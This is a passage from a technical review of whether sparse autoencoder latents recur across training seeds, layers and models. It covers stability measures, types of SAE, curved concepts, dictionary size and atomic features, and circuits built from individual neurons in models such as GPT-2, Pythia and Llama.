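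One result conflicts with the rest of McCann's study. He also trained a separate SAE on each Pythia run and compared their decoder vectors without rotating them. At the intermediate layers, the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. He concludes that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated spaces.

But an SAE's encoder and decoder work in the same space, because the decoder reconstructs the encoder's input. If a random rotation separates two models, it should also separate their decoder vectors. For 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions, the best match would then have a cosine of about 0.18. Even two SAEs on the same model don't usually match as well as McCann's did. EleutherAI matched only 53% of latents between two such SAEs.

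If the rotation is random, the activations contain no information about which direction in one model's coordinates corresponds to a given direction in the other's. The agreement must come from something else the SAEs share, and the obvious candidate is their starting weights. McCann doesn't say how he initialised them. If both SAEs started with the same decoder vectors of length 1, and training moved each vector by 0.3 in an unrelated direction, the final cosine between matching vectors would be about 0.92.

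The training data was only 65,536 tokens, which may have been too little to move the SAEs much further. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that when SAEs start from different seeds, their decoder vectors can still be no more alike than random ones after the reconstruction error has stopped falling. In a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, the error levelled off by epoch 20, while the average best cosine kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and reached only 0.73. A short training run from independent starting weights is therefore unlikely to produce 0.91.

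Shared starting weights could also explain why the decoders matched even though the transfer failed. With eight latents per dimension, a nearly random dictionary can reconstruct most activations if the encoder learns suitable weights, and those weights would depend on the model. This is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test with independent starting weights. The unrotated cosines should then fall to around 0.18. If the features are the same up to a rotation, rotating one dictionary by $R$ should raise them well above that.

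McCann is right that decoder cosines alone don't show whether a latent works in another setting. He recommends also reporting explained variance before and after rotation. For SAEs retrained on the same model, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) similarly recommends testing how matched features affect the model's output.

But his criticism of earlier work rests partly on a mistake. He writes in the paper that Bricken and colleagues reported decoder cosines in the high 0.9s between models, and he repeats the claim in the LessWrong post with a figure of about 0.9. Their 2023 comparison between transformers actually used activation correlation, which doesn't require the two models to share coordinates. Lan and colleagues, whom he also mentions, paired latents by activation correlation too.

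A free rotation also can't explain why neurons scored only 0.46 in 2023, because those neurons were ReLU units inside an MLP layer. They would have matched well if both runs had assigned the same features to single neurons.

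## Which features recur across autoencoder runs, and why others do not, 2026

A latent can fail to recur even when the model stays the same, and some latents were far more likely than others to recur across the nine SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on Pythia-160M. In 2026, several groups investigated which latents recur and why the others don't. Their studies vary the autoencoder, not the model, so they can't show whether a latent that appears in every SAE on GPT-2 would also appear if someone retrained GPT-2.

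### How often each latent reappears

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time, and saw the same billion tokens in the same order, so the runs differed only in their starting weights. One run serves as the anchor. For each latent $i$ in the anchor, they counted how many of the other $N = 95$ dictionaries contained a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7:

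$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

The share of runs with a match for a latent estimates its reappearance probability, the chance that a new SAE will contain something similar. A latent with a match in 76 of the 95 runs gets 0.80. The paper calls a latent stable if its estimate is at least 95% (a match in 91 or more runs) and unstable if it is at most 5% (a match in four or fewer).

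The latents' estimated probability of recurring averaged about 0.75. By these cut-offs, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. Chance can't produce such a spread, because if every latent had a true probability of 0.75, the estimates would have a standard deviation of only about 0.04 and almost none would reach 0.95.

The average of 0.75 is also the average share of the anchor's latents that have a match in another run, so it can be compared with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia-160M. They used a dictionary twice as wide and a stricter rule that also required the encoder vectors to match. One-to-one matching would have made little difference, since it picked almost the same latents.

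The share of unstable latents was very different at other layers and in other models. At layer 4 of GPT-2, 22% of latents were unstable, compared with 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. Dictionary width had no consistent effect. Increasing the width from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the unstable share from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

### What stable and unstable latents respond to

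Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each latent, then compared the explanations that predicted the latent's activity reasonably well. Unstable latents mostly respond to the surface form of words, such as "the substring 'wr' at the start of words" or names beginning with "Mc" or "Mac". Stable latents more often respond to phrases, grammatical roles and topics, such as expressions of purpose like "so as to", reflexive pronouns, or words related to peace. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% of the explanations for unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones. After seeing 100 labelled examples, GPT-5 sorted 100 explanations into the two classes with 88% accuracy.

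This need not contradict *Towards Universality*, in which the simplest features matched best between a transformer and a Mamba model. The simple features there were mostly latents for individual tokens, and the stable latents on GPT-2 also include many for single words. A latent for all words that start with "wr" groups several tokens, and another SAE could group them differently.

Unstable latents also matter less to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by removing random sets of latents, with four unstable latents removed for every stable one because stable latents fire on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. By those averages, the removed unstable latents fired about 1.6 times as often in total as the removed stable ones. Yet removing them barely changed explained variance, while removing the stable latents lowered it substantially. The model's next-token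 loss followed the same pattern when the resulting reconstructions replaced its activations.

This seems to conflict with Delisle and Tan, who found that the most important latents in TopK SAEs were among the least reproducible. They traced the problem to massive activations. Gerasimov and colleagues normalised the activations before training, which may have reduced it. Removing random samples also doesn't test the 50 most important latents.

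Their small effect may be one reason why these latents are unstable. An SAE learns by reducing its reconstruction error, so it has little incentive to get a direction exactly right if the direction hardly affects the error. Gerasimov and colleagues tried a loss that gives more weight to directions with little variance,

$$r^{\top}(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha}\, r$$

where $r$ is the reconstruction error, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations and $\lambda$ is a small constant. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary squared error. Raising $\alpha$ towards 1 reduced the share of unstable latents, as one would expect, but made explained variance much worse.

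### More training and other types of SAE

More training makes more features recur, but with diminishing returns. In the main GPT-2 setting, the share of unstable features fell early in training and levelled off near 8% after 10 billion tokens, ten times the usual budget. The stable share kept growing, but at a slowing rate.

SAEs need much less training data to reconstruct well than to learn reproducible latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference by 25 million tokens. But under the encoder-and-decoder rule, a BatchTopK SAE shared only 2% of its latents with the reference after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million.

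These SAEs probably started from the same weights as the reference. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which has at most a 1 in 16,384 probability of happening by chance for each pair. SAEs with independent starting weights might therefore share even fewer latents.

The type of SAE has a larger effect than extra training. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$.

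| Type of SAE | Latents active per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
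| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |

With just over 60 latents active, the ReLU SAE has almost no unstable latents, but it leaves 17% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11% for TopK. Among the TopK SAEs, a higher $k$ likewise improves the reconstruction but makes the latents less stable.

The trade-off between stability and explained variance isn't strict, though. JumpReLU with 93 active latents explains as much variance as TopK with 80, and has only a third as many unstable latents. Its code is slightly less sparse, so a fair comparison has to include sparsity as well as stability and explained variance. These results support Paulo and Belrose against Song and colleagues on whether ReLU or TopK SAEs are more consistent, at least for this layer of GPT-2.

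### Recovering a plane but not the directions in it

When a latent has no match in another run, the second SAE may have missed something, or it may have represented the same part of activation space with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the latter is often true.

They measured how many dimensions the unstable latents occupy. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the singular values of a matrix of decoder vectors and $q_k = \sigma_k / \sum_j \sigma_j$, the effective rank is

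$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k\right)$$

The effective rank is $m$ if the vectors spread equally over $m$ perpendicular directions. It was about 500 for unstable latents (0.65 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions) and about 620 for an equal number of stable ones (0.81).

The region that unstable latents occupy also recurs across runs. The main directions of one run's unstable latents describe a second run's unstable latents about as well as the second run's own main directions do. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder vectors in one SAE worked almost as well on another.

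To show how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features had unrestricted directions, while the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 unrestricted features almost perfectly. The features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the region their latents covered was clearly more similar between runs than chance would predict. The SAEs had roughly recovered the plane, but not the individual directions in it.

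Sparsity normally lets an SAE separate features, but it doesn't help much when the features lie in the same plane. The sum of two features in the plane is another vector in it, so it can look like a third feature or the sum of a different pair. If all features are equally likely, about half of the data points contain at least two from the plane. The SAE then has many reasonable ways to divide the plane among its latents, and the starting weights can determine which one it learns.

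The figure of 0.25 is still surprisingly low. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of nearly 46 degrees, so four evenly spaced latents would be enough to match every direction in the plane. If an SAE had close to 20 latents in the plane, they should therefore appear to recur almost perfectly, even if their directions were arbitrary. Either the latents pointed partly out of the plane, or very few of them lay close to it, or the experiment used a stricter matching rule.

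In GPT-2, the unstable latents cover hundreds of dimensions, where arbitrary directions would fail to match. With two random sets of 1,600 directions in 500 dimensions, a direction's best match in the other set typically has a cosine of about 0.15. The explanation is plausible for GPT-2, but 500 dimensions out of 768 isn't a very restricted region. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial data show only that such a mechanism is possible, and that other causes may make some latents unstable.

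### Curved and multidimensional concepts

Some concepts may have no natural set of directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B represents concepts such as days of the week, years, colours and temperature. The activations lie along smooth curves and surfaces, with similar values close together. When they moved an activation gradually from the centre for Wednesday to the centre for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses this arrangement.

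An SAE can represent a curved concept compactly if a small, fixed group of latents spans the whole curve. For a concept that needs $m$ dimensions, Bhalla and colleagues require a group $S$ of at most $m$ latents such that

$$\left\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x)\, d_i \right\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

for every point $x$ on the curve. Alternatively, the SAE can tile the curve, so that each latent responds to one stretch of it. They trained five types of SAE on Llama and found that all of them tended towards a muddled mixture, in which many overlapping latents shared one concept. For years, most SAEs had latents for the last digit, which fired once every ten years, and others for the decade.

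If several tilings reconstruct a curve equally well, different seeds could easily produce different ones. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that unstable latents are expected and don't mean the SAE has failed. Their experiments varied the SAE's type, width and sparsity but not its seed, so the claim about seeds is a prediction.

For a simple circle, the 0.7 matching rule could hide this kind of instability. Suppose seven latents in one SAE tile a circle of weekdays, and the latents in another SAE are each shifted half a day later. Each latent would then be about 26 degrees from its nearest match in the other SAE, a cosine of 0.90, so all seven would count as recurring. A curved concept would make latents fail the rule only if it extended over more dimensions or if the latents mixed it with something else.

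### The one-pass encoder as another cause

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, blame the encoder for part of the inconsistency. An SAE's encoder estimates which latents are active in a single pass. If those estimates are poor, training adjusts the decoder vectors using the wrong latents. They replaced the encoder with a step-by-step search for the best sparse combination on every input,

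$$a(x) = \arg\min_{a \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a - b\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$$

TopK SAEs recovered 3,072 features almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.98, on artificial data with 768 dimensions and about 60 features active at a time. With 12,288 features, the average fell to 0.18, about the same as for an unrelated dictionary. The new method recovered the features nearly perfectly in both cases. The features had random directions and didn't share a plane, so latents can be unstable even when the data have a single correct set of features.

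On real vision and language models, the method raised agreement between seeds by 17.6% over the average of six types of SAE. The encoder may not account for all of this gain, because the method also refits the strength of each active latent and discourages similar latents from firing together. Like any stronger method, it might also find features that the model itself can't access.

### Predicting stability from a single run

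Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tested whether six statistics from one SAE could predict which latents would recur. In their Pythia-70m SAEs, they compared the stable latents with those that had no match in either of the other two runs. They excluded latents with one match and those that rarely fired.

Accuracy is reported as AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

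| Statistic | What it measures | AUROC on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | average decoder cosine with the ten nearest latents in the same SAE | 0.816 |
| Reconstruction contribution | rise in error when the latent is set to zero | 0.802 |
| Mean activation | average strength when the latent fires | 0.780 |
| Encoder norm | length of the encoder vector | 0.614 |
| Activation frequency | share of tokens on which the latent fires | 0.610 |
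| Encoder bias | offset that raises or lowers the latent's input | 0.545 |

A classifier using all six statistics scored 0.869. It did nearly as well on larger Pythia models as classifiers trained directly on those models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.41, worse than guessing, until Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics for that model, which raised the score to 0.77.

Latents in crowded regions were more likely to recur than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because every SAE might have to learn an isolated direction, while the latents in a crowded region could vary more between runs. They suggest that crowded regions may correspond to important concepts that every SAE represents with many latents.

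A simpler explanation would be that a latent in a crowded region is more likely to be close to some vector in another SAE, even an unrelated one. Lim and colleagues tested this with their randomly rotated dictionaries, which still have crowded regions. No pair reached a cosine of 0.7 after the rotation, so they labelled the closest pairs as stable, in the same proportion as before. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance.

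Activation patterns were evidence against the remaining possibility, that a crowded latent matched a near neighbour of its true counterpart. Near neighbours fire on few of the same tokens, but the best matches had a median activation correlation of 0.95 in the most crowded tenth of latents, compared with 0.87 in the most isolated tenth.

Lim and colleagues see the check on activations as evidence against the idea that latents match only because they occupy a shared subspace. The check does show that the matches of stable latents are genuine, but it didn't cover unstable latents, and Gerasimov and colleagues used the subspace to explain why those fail to match.

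The SAEs with $k = 256$, in which only 3% of latents were stable, are hard to interpret because only 21% of their latents were live, meaning that they fired regularly. These SAEs are hardly sparse, since about 1,750 live latents have to fill 256 places on every token and each would have to fire on about 15% of tokens on average, compared with less than 1% at $k = 64$.

Dead latents can't fully explain the instability, because few of the live latents were stable either. But the live latents had to reconstruct the activations without the dead ones, and might have been more stable in an SAE with few dead latents. The number of active features may also matter. In compressed sensing, recovering $k$ active features out of $n$ takes on the order of $k\ln(n/k)$ dimensions. That is about 310 for $k = 64$ and 890 for $k = 256$, while Pythia-70m has only 512, so there may be no unique sparse solution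 with 256 features active at once.

### Recurrence in a random model

Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights to test whether stable latents appear even when the model has learned nothing. Over a wide range of cosine thresholds, the share of stable latents fell sharply, and most latents were unstable. Automatic explanations didn't expose the problem, because latents from the random model could still score well. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a similar result from Korznikov and colleagues, in which random features matched trained SAEs on automatic interpretation.

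This control is partial evidence against the concern that latents for single tokens might recur whatever the model has learned. Both models processed text, but only the trained one produced many stable latents. However, the random model gives each of its 50,257 tokens an unrelated vector, and an SAE with 16,384 latents can't have one for each, so different SAEs may have covered different tokens. Some stable latents in the trained model may therefore still mainly reflect the text.

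In the abstract of the conference version, Gerasimov and colleagues recommend stability as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". The results from the random model support using it as a null check. Using it to decide whether a latent is faithful to the model is riskier, since two latents can have similar directions and still do different things.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests whether matching latents from different seeds have similar effects on a model's output, using two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. It removes a latent's contribution from one layer and records how the output changes, then does the same with the matching latent from another seed. A pair passes if the squared difference between the two changes is at most 25% of the squared size of the first change. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. With shuffled matches,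 none passed.

Every pair that passed had both an encoder and a decoder cosine above 0.7. But many pairs above those thresholds still failed, between 11% and 41% depending on the setting. A formula in the paper shows why. Relative to the first latent's contribution, the squared difference between the two latents' contributions to the layer is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between their activations, and $r$ is the ratio of their activation sizes. Even if the activations agree perfectly and $r$ has its best possible value, a decoder cosine of 0.7 leaves a difference of 0.51. Getting below 0.25 requires a cosine of at least 0.87. A threshold of 0.7 is strict enough to exclude accidental matches, but too loose to guarantee that two latents are interchangeable.

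### Building an SAE from recurring latents

To build a more reproducible SAE from recurring latents, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder vectors of separately trained SAEs and removed near-duplicates. They used the 16,384 vectors with the highest reappearance probability as the starting dictionary of a new SAE, then trained it on only about 2 million tokens. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable latents, even with a modest number of source runs. An SAE built from the vectors least likely to reappear did worse than one that started from random weights and trained for the same time.

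On standard benchmarks, the pooled SAE did slightly better than the ordinary one on automatic interpretation (0.850 against 0.818) and slightly worse on two tests that remove latents to change a classifier's behaviour. During the brief training, some of the pooled SAE's latents moved towards directions with a lower reappearance probability, so the reconstruction loss seems to favour a few directions that don't recur reliably.

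The pooled SAE is stable largely because the method keeps only vectors that had already recurred. As *Ablating Archetypes* argues, agreement between SAEs with the same starting dictionary isn't evidence that training leads them to the same solution. A more demanding test would build two pooled SAEs from separate sets of runs and measure how many latents they share.

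## Neurons, features or subspaces as the unit of analysis

Even if an SAE learned the same latents in every training run, those latents might still be the wrong parts of the network to study. Researchers disagree about whether to study features, neurons or subspaces, and they often rely on different kinds of evidence.

### From recurrence to reality

Arguments for using features as the unit of analysis often start with recurrence. A latent that recurs in separate models, as in the two transformers of 2023, is unlikely to be an accident of fitting one SAE. But the recurrence could still come from the shared training text or SAE design rather than from a feature that the models use.

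The value of recurrence as evidence therefore depends on how often a latent would recur anyway:

$$\frac{P(\text{latent recurs} \mid \text{the models use the feature})}{P(\text{latent recurs} \mid \text{they do not})}$$

Suppose that latents for features the models use recur 95% of the time. If latents that reflect only the text and the SAE recur 90% of the time, the ratio of the two rates is 1.06, and recurrence is almost no evidence that the models use a feature. If they recur 5% of the time, the ratio is 19. Latents from the GPT-2 with random weights were mostly unstable, which suggests that the rate for latents reflecting only the text and the SAE is fairly low, although that test retrained only the SAE.

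Another way to test the argument is to change the training text. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, one containing only datasets built from Wikipedia and another only datasets that were not. The SAEs read embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. Between any two collections, 26% to 59% of the decoder vectors matched at a cosine of at least 0.7. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, at most 15% of directions matched, and the median was 1%. This isn't a very demanding comparison, because some of the collections overlapped and principal components are easy to disturb. Still, the latents don't depend only on the particular text used to train the SAE.

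The same paper also compared two embedding models from different developers, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Of the 131,072 latents in each SAE, only about 11,000 (8%) had a one-to-one match with an activation correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 (21%) had a match with a correlation of at least 0.5. But the matched latents include features for trade tariffs, mechanical bearings and trigonometric half-angle identities. Matches on such specific topics are harder to dismiss than matches between latents for single tokens.

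A unit that doesn't recur can still be real, because a network might rely heavily on a neuron that has no counterpart in any other run.

### What larger dictionaries add

A more ambitious hope is that the latents together form the correct list of a model's features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call such a list canonical if it is unique (there is only one), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its entries divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs of different sizes.

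For completeness, they used a method called SAE stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Take a latent with activation $z$ and a decoder vector $d$ of length 1, and let $r$ be the smaller SAE's reconstruction error. If we ignore a small adjustment to the offsets, adding the latent changes the squared error by

$$\lVert r - z\,d\rVert^2 - \lVert r\rVert^2 = z^2 - 2z\,(r \cdot d)$$

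If the smaller SAE already reconstructs this part of the activation, $r \cdot d$ is close to 0 and the error rises by about $z^2$. If it misses this part entirely, $r \cdot d$ is close to $z$ and the error falls by about $z^2$.

Leask and colleagues did this with eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two on Gemma 2 2B. When they added latents from the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent one, the ones whose decoder cosine with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to reduce the reconstruction error. They call these novel latents, and found 657 of them, or 43% of the larger dictionary. One responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest latents in the smaller SAE have cosines of about 0.3 with it. Where this latent is active, reconstruction error rises by 0.589 in the smaller SAE and by 0.293 in the larger one.

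Latents above the threshold mostly duplicate latents in the smaller SAE, so Leask and colleagues swapped them in for their counterparts instead of adding them. They went from 768 latents to 12,288 in four stages, adding novel latents and then swapping the others in groups. Reconstruction improved on average during both the additions and the swaps.

This is good evidence that the smaller SAEs are incomplete. It is less clear how much of the novelty comes from the greater width, because a second SAE of the same size would also have some latents without a counterpart. Stitching two SAEs of equal size but different seeds would provide a baseline.

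### Latents made of other latents

Some latents in the larger SAEs each resembled a combination of several latents in the smaller one. Sparsity can encourage this. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. A small SAE could use six latents and activate two for a blue square. A larger one could use nine, one for each combination, and activate only one.

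An L1 penalty favours adding a latent for a combination such as "blue square", even if the model itself has no separate feature for it. If the directions for blue and square are perpendicular and each has strength 1, two separate latents have a total activation of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them produces the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, which lowers the penalty by 29%.

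Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in a real dictionary by training a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each decoder vector. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, German things, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. It split a latent for the Android operating system into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

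The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. The best four out of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 7% of a random vector in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so the decoder vectors share a lot of structure. The meta-SAE's latents also resembled latents from an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each one with the nearest ordinary latent and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse.

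But shared structure doesn't prove that a latent is a compound. A model might have a genuine Einstein feature and store it near its features for scientists and Germany because it uses them in similar contexts. The meta-SAE would then decompose the Einstein latent in the same way, and the 45% of variance it leaves unexplained could include whatever is specific to Einstein. The experiment shows that many latents can be approximated by combinations of others, but not that the model builds them that way.

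Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe finding features as a search for useful ways to divide activation space into categories, which can be divided again. They also argue that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow.

### A testable definition of atomic features

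*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* argues the opposite, that models do have a unique set of features and that larger SAEs recover more of them. Its starting assumption is that every activation vector has the form

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

where the columns of $A$ are the atomic directions and at most $K$ entries of $z(x)$ are non-zero. The entries can't be negative. The directions must also be different enough that two sparse combinations never give nearly the same vector.

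The paper proves that if the activations are varied enough, no other dictionary of this kind can reproduce them exactly with fewer than $K$ latents at a time. A dictionary with fewer latents in total must sometimes use at least twice as many at once.

The theorem requires the strengths of active features to vary independently, so the coloured shapes example doesn't contradict it. That example treats colours and shapes as simply present or absent, which lets nine combined latents reproduce everything with one active at a time instead of two. If blue can be strong while square is weak, the activations fill a plane, and a single direction can't reproduce them. Whether real features vary like this is therefore an important part of the disagreement. Real SAEs also only approximate the activations, so a combined latent can be worthwhile even if it isn't exact.

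A second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every atomic feature. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, a good enough dictionary of size $m$ recovers every feature for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $T(m)$ is the sum of these shares for all features beyond the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. In other words, a small SAE should find the most common features, and a larger one should keep them and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak, however. If feature frequencies fall with the square of their rank, the number of guaranteed features grows only as $\sqrt{m}$, which is about 360 for a dictionary of 131,072, up to a constant. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share.

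The paper tests the theory with SAEs of nine sizes trained on about 90 million texts. The table gives results for the Gemini embeddings, including the cross-seed comparison.

| Latents | Active at a time | Matched in a same-size SAE with a new seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

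As the dictionary grows, the share of latents that match across seeds falls, but the number that match rises steeply. This partly reconciles the theory with Paulo and Belrose, because larger SAEs can have more latents in common even though a larger share of each dictionary is unreliable. The last row shows that changing the size loses only slightly more matches than changing the seed. At 32,768 latents, most of the directions that disappear in larger SAEs might also be missing from a second SAE of the same size.

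The theory doesn't predict how many latents should fail to match, so the 45.5% without a cross-seed match at the largest size tested doesn't refute it. A better test is whether common features recur more often than rare ones. In the embedding models, a latent's frequency predicted whether it would persist in all larger SAEs, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 for SAEs of 16,384 to 65,536 latents. The evidence from ordinary language models is less clear. For retrained SAEs on Pythia-70m, Lim and colleagues found an AUROC of only 0.61 for activation frequency. In the Pythia-160M experiment, Paulo and Belrose found that the latents that fired most often appeared in all nine SAEs, but many latents without a counterpart fired more often than the typical shared latent.

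The theory could also explain feature splitting. A dictionary that is too small or too sparse may learn mixtures of atomic directions, which the paper calls molecules. The Einstein latent could be one. In a wide enough SAE with enough latents active, the mixtures should separate and the broader features should return.

In the SAE with 512 latents, one latent for words that begin with "a" fired on 88% to 100% of the words in each of four groups ("ab", "ah", "ap" and "as"). With 2,048 latents, the broad latent missed most of the words in three of the groups, and narrower latents fired on them instead. With 131,072 latents, a broad latent again fired on at least 93% of each group, alongside the narrow ones. This loss of coverage disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many latents at a time as the largest, so overly strict sparsity may have caused it.

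To identify molecules, though, the paper uses the latents of its largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms, and these could also be mixtures. Training a meta-SAE on them would be an obvious way to check. Some indirect evidence suggests that the latents have separated. Among those for words beginning with "a", the median cosine between decoder vectors fell from 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the largest. The theory also needs testing on residual streams, as the paper acknowledges, because most of the disagreement between seeds has been found in ordinary language models rather than embedding models.

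### Neurons as exact parts of the network

Whether or not they recur across runs, neurons have the advantage of already being in the network, so nobody has to fit an approximation to find them. An SAE leaves a reconstruction error, and if that error affects the model's output, an explanation in terms of latents has to include a part that nobody can interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues add in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that training new SAEs for many checkpoints of a model takes a lot of compute, whereas the neurons are always available.

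The usual objection to using neurons as the unit of analysis is that they are polysemantic, so an explanation would need too many of them. Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by looking for circuits, the sets of units responsible for a particular behaviour. The task was subject-verb agreement. For example, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They measured this preference as the difference between the two verbs' logits.

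To evaluate a circuit $C$, they replaced the activation of every unit outside it with that unit's average and measured the score again. If $m$ is the average score, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ means that every unit has its average value. If the full model scores 5, the circuit scores 4.6 and the score with all units averaged is 1, the faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.90. They also did the reverse, averaging the units in the circuit and keeping the rest. A good circuit has a faithfulness close to 1, and the score for everything outside it is close to 0.

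About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each position in the text, were enough for near-perfect scores on both measures. Circuits of SAE latents needed about as many units, and could also include the reconstruction error as a unit.

Earlier studies reached a different conclusion partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output as their "neurons". Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many of these coordinates as true neurons. They also chose units with a better method, which multiplies the change in a unit's activation between the two versions of a sentence by an estimate of how strongly the unit affects the score. The estimate is computed with the model's nonlinear operations replaced by linear approximations. With the older method, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of latents.

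The result weakens the claim that neurons are impractical, but it doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning. If the model spread each of 20 relevant features over ten neurons, the circuit would also contain 200 neurons. The same neurons could respond to unrelated things in other sentences, and this test wouldn't detect that.

Arora and colleagues also studied how a version of Llama answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method found 257 neurons that contributed to the answer, from which they chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including ones for Dallas, Texas and naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the activation of a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of the 50 questions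 they tested.

The six groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found with learned features in a different model. This could mean that the same steps recur across models even if the individual units differ. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers picked the 23 neurons by hand and already knew the earlier groups. The study also gives no evidence on whether the neuron that controls capitals would reappear if someone retrained Llama. It might well not, given how few neurons recur in other models.

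### Axes that partly recur

Neuroscientists also debate whether individual neurons matter or only the pattern of activity across many of them. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report that the axes of sensory brain systems (single coordinates, such as the response of one neuron) are consistent between individuals. They found the same consistency between image networks with different architectures and training goals, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. A randomly rotated set of axes would carry the same information but match less well, so the axes aren't arbitrary. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* investigates one possible cause, that nonlinear activation functions make some axes more useful than others for the network's task.

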